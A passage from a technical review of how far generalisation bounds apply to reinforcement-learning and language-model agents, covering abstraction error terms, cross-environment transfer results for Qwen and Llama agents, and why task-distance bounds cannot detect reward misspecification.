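Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value, and the subscripts mark errors in reward and in transitions. The approximation error is the mismatch between the real environment and the abstract model. The estimation error is the difference between the abstract models for the training and test tasks. Each error is an average over visits, and the sum includes the visits of both the optimal policy and the agent's own policy on the test task.

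Adding abstract states reduces the approximation error, but the agent is then more likely to meet some it never visited in training. In a corollary, Mustakim and Lehnert account for this with a term proportional to $(n-1)/(T+n-1)$, for $n$ abstract states and $T$ training steps. After 900 steps, the fraction is about 0.01 with 11 abstract states and 0.1 with 101. The corollary assumes that the visit frequencies in training and test are drawn at random from all possible frequencies, which is convenient for the proof but hard to justify for a particular pair of tasks.

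Their main example is a version of the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves on an infinite grid and learns only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. It trains within three steps of the goal and is then tested from as far as 50 steps away. Its policy depends on the last $k$ moves and signals, and $k = 4$ worked best. One or two steps held too little information, while longer histories often contained sequences that never occurred in training. The researchers computed the policy by listing every possible history, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could learn to group histories this way.

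A small set of abstract states can also omit a distinction that matters in the new task. If an agent in CoinRun distinguishes only "at the end of the level" from "not yet there", its model predicts the training rewards perfectly. When the coin moves, the reward for reaching the end drops from 10 to 0. In the theorem, this change is estimation error, and more training on the same levels would not reduce it.

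Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that robust generalisation may come from fewer abstract states rather than larger models. In the warehouse results of Hidaoui and colleagues, larger networks did better on unfamiliar tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the suggestion, since a network with more parameters need not distinguish more situations.

### What one can measure before deployment

| Quantity | Before deployment |
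|---|---|
| Loss in the training environments | Measurable with a good reference policy |
| Discrepancy between training environments (Han and colleagues) | A search over policies gives a lower limit |
| Discrepancy between training and target (Han and colleagues) | Requires observations from the target |
| Difference between codes for the same state (Han and colleagues) | Measurable wherever the designer can reproduce the state |
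| Approximation and estimation errors (Mustakim and Lehnert) | Require the test task's rewards, dynamics and optimal policy |
| Largest loss over all levels (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | A search over levels gives a lower limit |

The difference between codes is the most practical of these. In the door-opening task, versions of the method with smaller differences in the test environments also performed better there. This difference is a stand-in, not a bound, and Han and colleagues say that the remaining terms are hard to quantify without a particular task in mind. If samples of the target environment are available, running the held-out test procedure on them measures the loss directly.

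### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads its task in words, so it is told when the task changes. But it has no library of policies to re-evaluate, and reinforcement learning in one environment can change how it acts in others.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA a question-answering task with a search engine, TextCraft a crafting game, ALFWorld a simulated household and BabyAI a grid world. These are the average scores of the larger model, out of 100:

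| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the larger model's scores by an average of 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Training in a different environment therefore gave only about 8% of the gain from training in the environment itself, and about 7% for the smaller model. Transfer within an environment was much better. Training on the easier half of WebShop's tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder half from 17.4 to 77.5.

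Xi and colleagues compare environments on five yes-or-no properties, such as whether the agent receives a list of valid actions, but give no numerical distance between them. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five properties, yet the larger model scores 31.5 in ALFWorld after training in TextCraft, against 92 after training in ALFWorld itself.

No distance that depends only on the two environments could predict these results. After training on BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, a drop that Xi and colleagues attribute to reliance on BabyAI's lists of valid actions. After the same training, the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Transfer also depends on direction. For the larger model, training on SearchQA added 18 points to the WebShop score, while training on WebShop added 2 points to the SearchQA score.

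In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), training in one environment usually made agents worse in others. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. After a warm-up on example transcripts from three of these, they trained the model in one environment at a time. All twelve scores in the other environments fell, by 4 points on average.

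Liu and colleagues found that performance in other environments tended to drop less when the training environment had more information in each state, measured in characters, and required harder planning, measured by how many steps the agent takes. Training on Sokoban or SciWorld, which rank fairly high on both, preserved the most performance elsewhere. Realism and similarity of text mattered less. Agents trained on Sokoban scored 13 in SciWorld and those trained on ALFWorld scored 10, even though ALFWorld resembles SciWorld far more. They acknowledge that results from four environments are only indicative.

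They then added irrelevant text to the states in half of the training episodes. After the warm-up, this raised the combined score in other environments by 6% to 33%, depending on the training environment. This is better evidence than the correlation, because only the text changed. Neither property is a distance, though, because each describes a single environment rather than a pair.

Both studies used small models that are far behind the strongest current ones, so the numbers may not carry over.

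### Why the theorems do not apply

These agents have no agreed common feature space. If we treat all text as a common set of states and actions, "open fridge" does something in ALFWorld but is invalid in WebShop. The change in dynamics is then as large as it can be, so every bound that depends on it is vacuous.

The training tasks are also largely unknown. Much of what a language model can do comes from pretraining on text, so the nearest training task may not be in any list of reinforcement-learning environments. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), mathematics, code and science transfer well because pretraining text contains so much of them, while abstract logic benefits little. The warm-up of Liu and colleagues had a similar effect. Training on Sokoban lowered the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 without the warm-up, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it, although the two environments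 were the same in both cases. On Sokoban, which was not in the warm-up data, the warmed-up model lost more. The bounds also depend on how far the model is from optimal on each of these tasks, which nobody knows.

Long horizons make matters worse. Suppose a new environment has the same criterion for success but moves up to a fraction $q$ of the probability at each step. By Lobel and Parr's overlap argument, reusing the old optimal policy for $T$ steps lowers the success rate by at most

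$$2\big(1-(1-q)^T\big).$$

For the 20 turns that Xi and colleagues allow in their tests, this bound is vacuous once $q$ reaches 3.4%. For 1,000 steps, it is vacuous once $q$ reaches 0.07%.

### What a small distance would assure

If someone overcame these obstacles and showed that a new task is close to one on which the agent is near-optimal in every state, the agent would lose little of the stated reward. It could still behave badly in ways the reward does not measure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people intended. We can't detect misspecification by measuring the distance between tasks.

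The robot arm's reward, for example, depends only on how close the tip is to the target. A policy that knocks a glass off the table on the way has the same value as one that reaches the target just as quickly and leaves the glass standing. If both are optimal, both have zero loss. The broken glass is an unmeasured residual, so no bound includes it until the designer adds a feature for it.
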